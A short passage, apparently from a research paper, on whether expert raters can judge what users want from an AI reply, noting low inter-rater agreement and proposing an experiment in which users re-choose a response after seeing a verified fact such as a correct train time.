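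The participants missed something the experts could see. But a person who is venting may want a friend to take their side, and then a reply that endorses their view serves their intent even if a clinician would advise against it. Experts can identify that a response contains endorsement, or that it could be harmful, without identifying what the user wanted. Their ratings are also noisy, since the two experts' kappa for endorsement was only 0.40.

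Researchers could test premise 4 directly by combining these checks. They would ask users for their goals and preferred response, show them a verified fact such as the correct train time, and let them choose again. If the traveler switches to the reply with the right time, their first choice was a poor report of what they wanted. If they keep the neater reply, the researcher may have misunderstood the goal. A control group would choose again without seeing the fact, to separate its effect from ordinary wavering.
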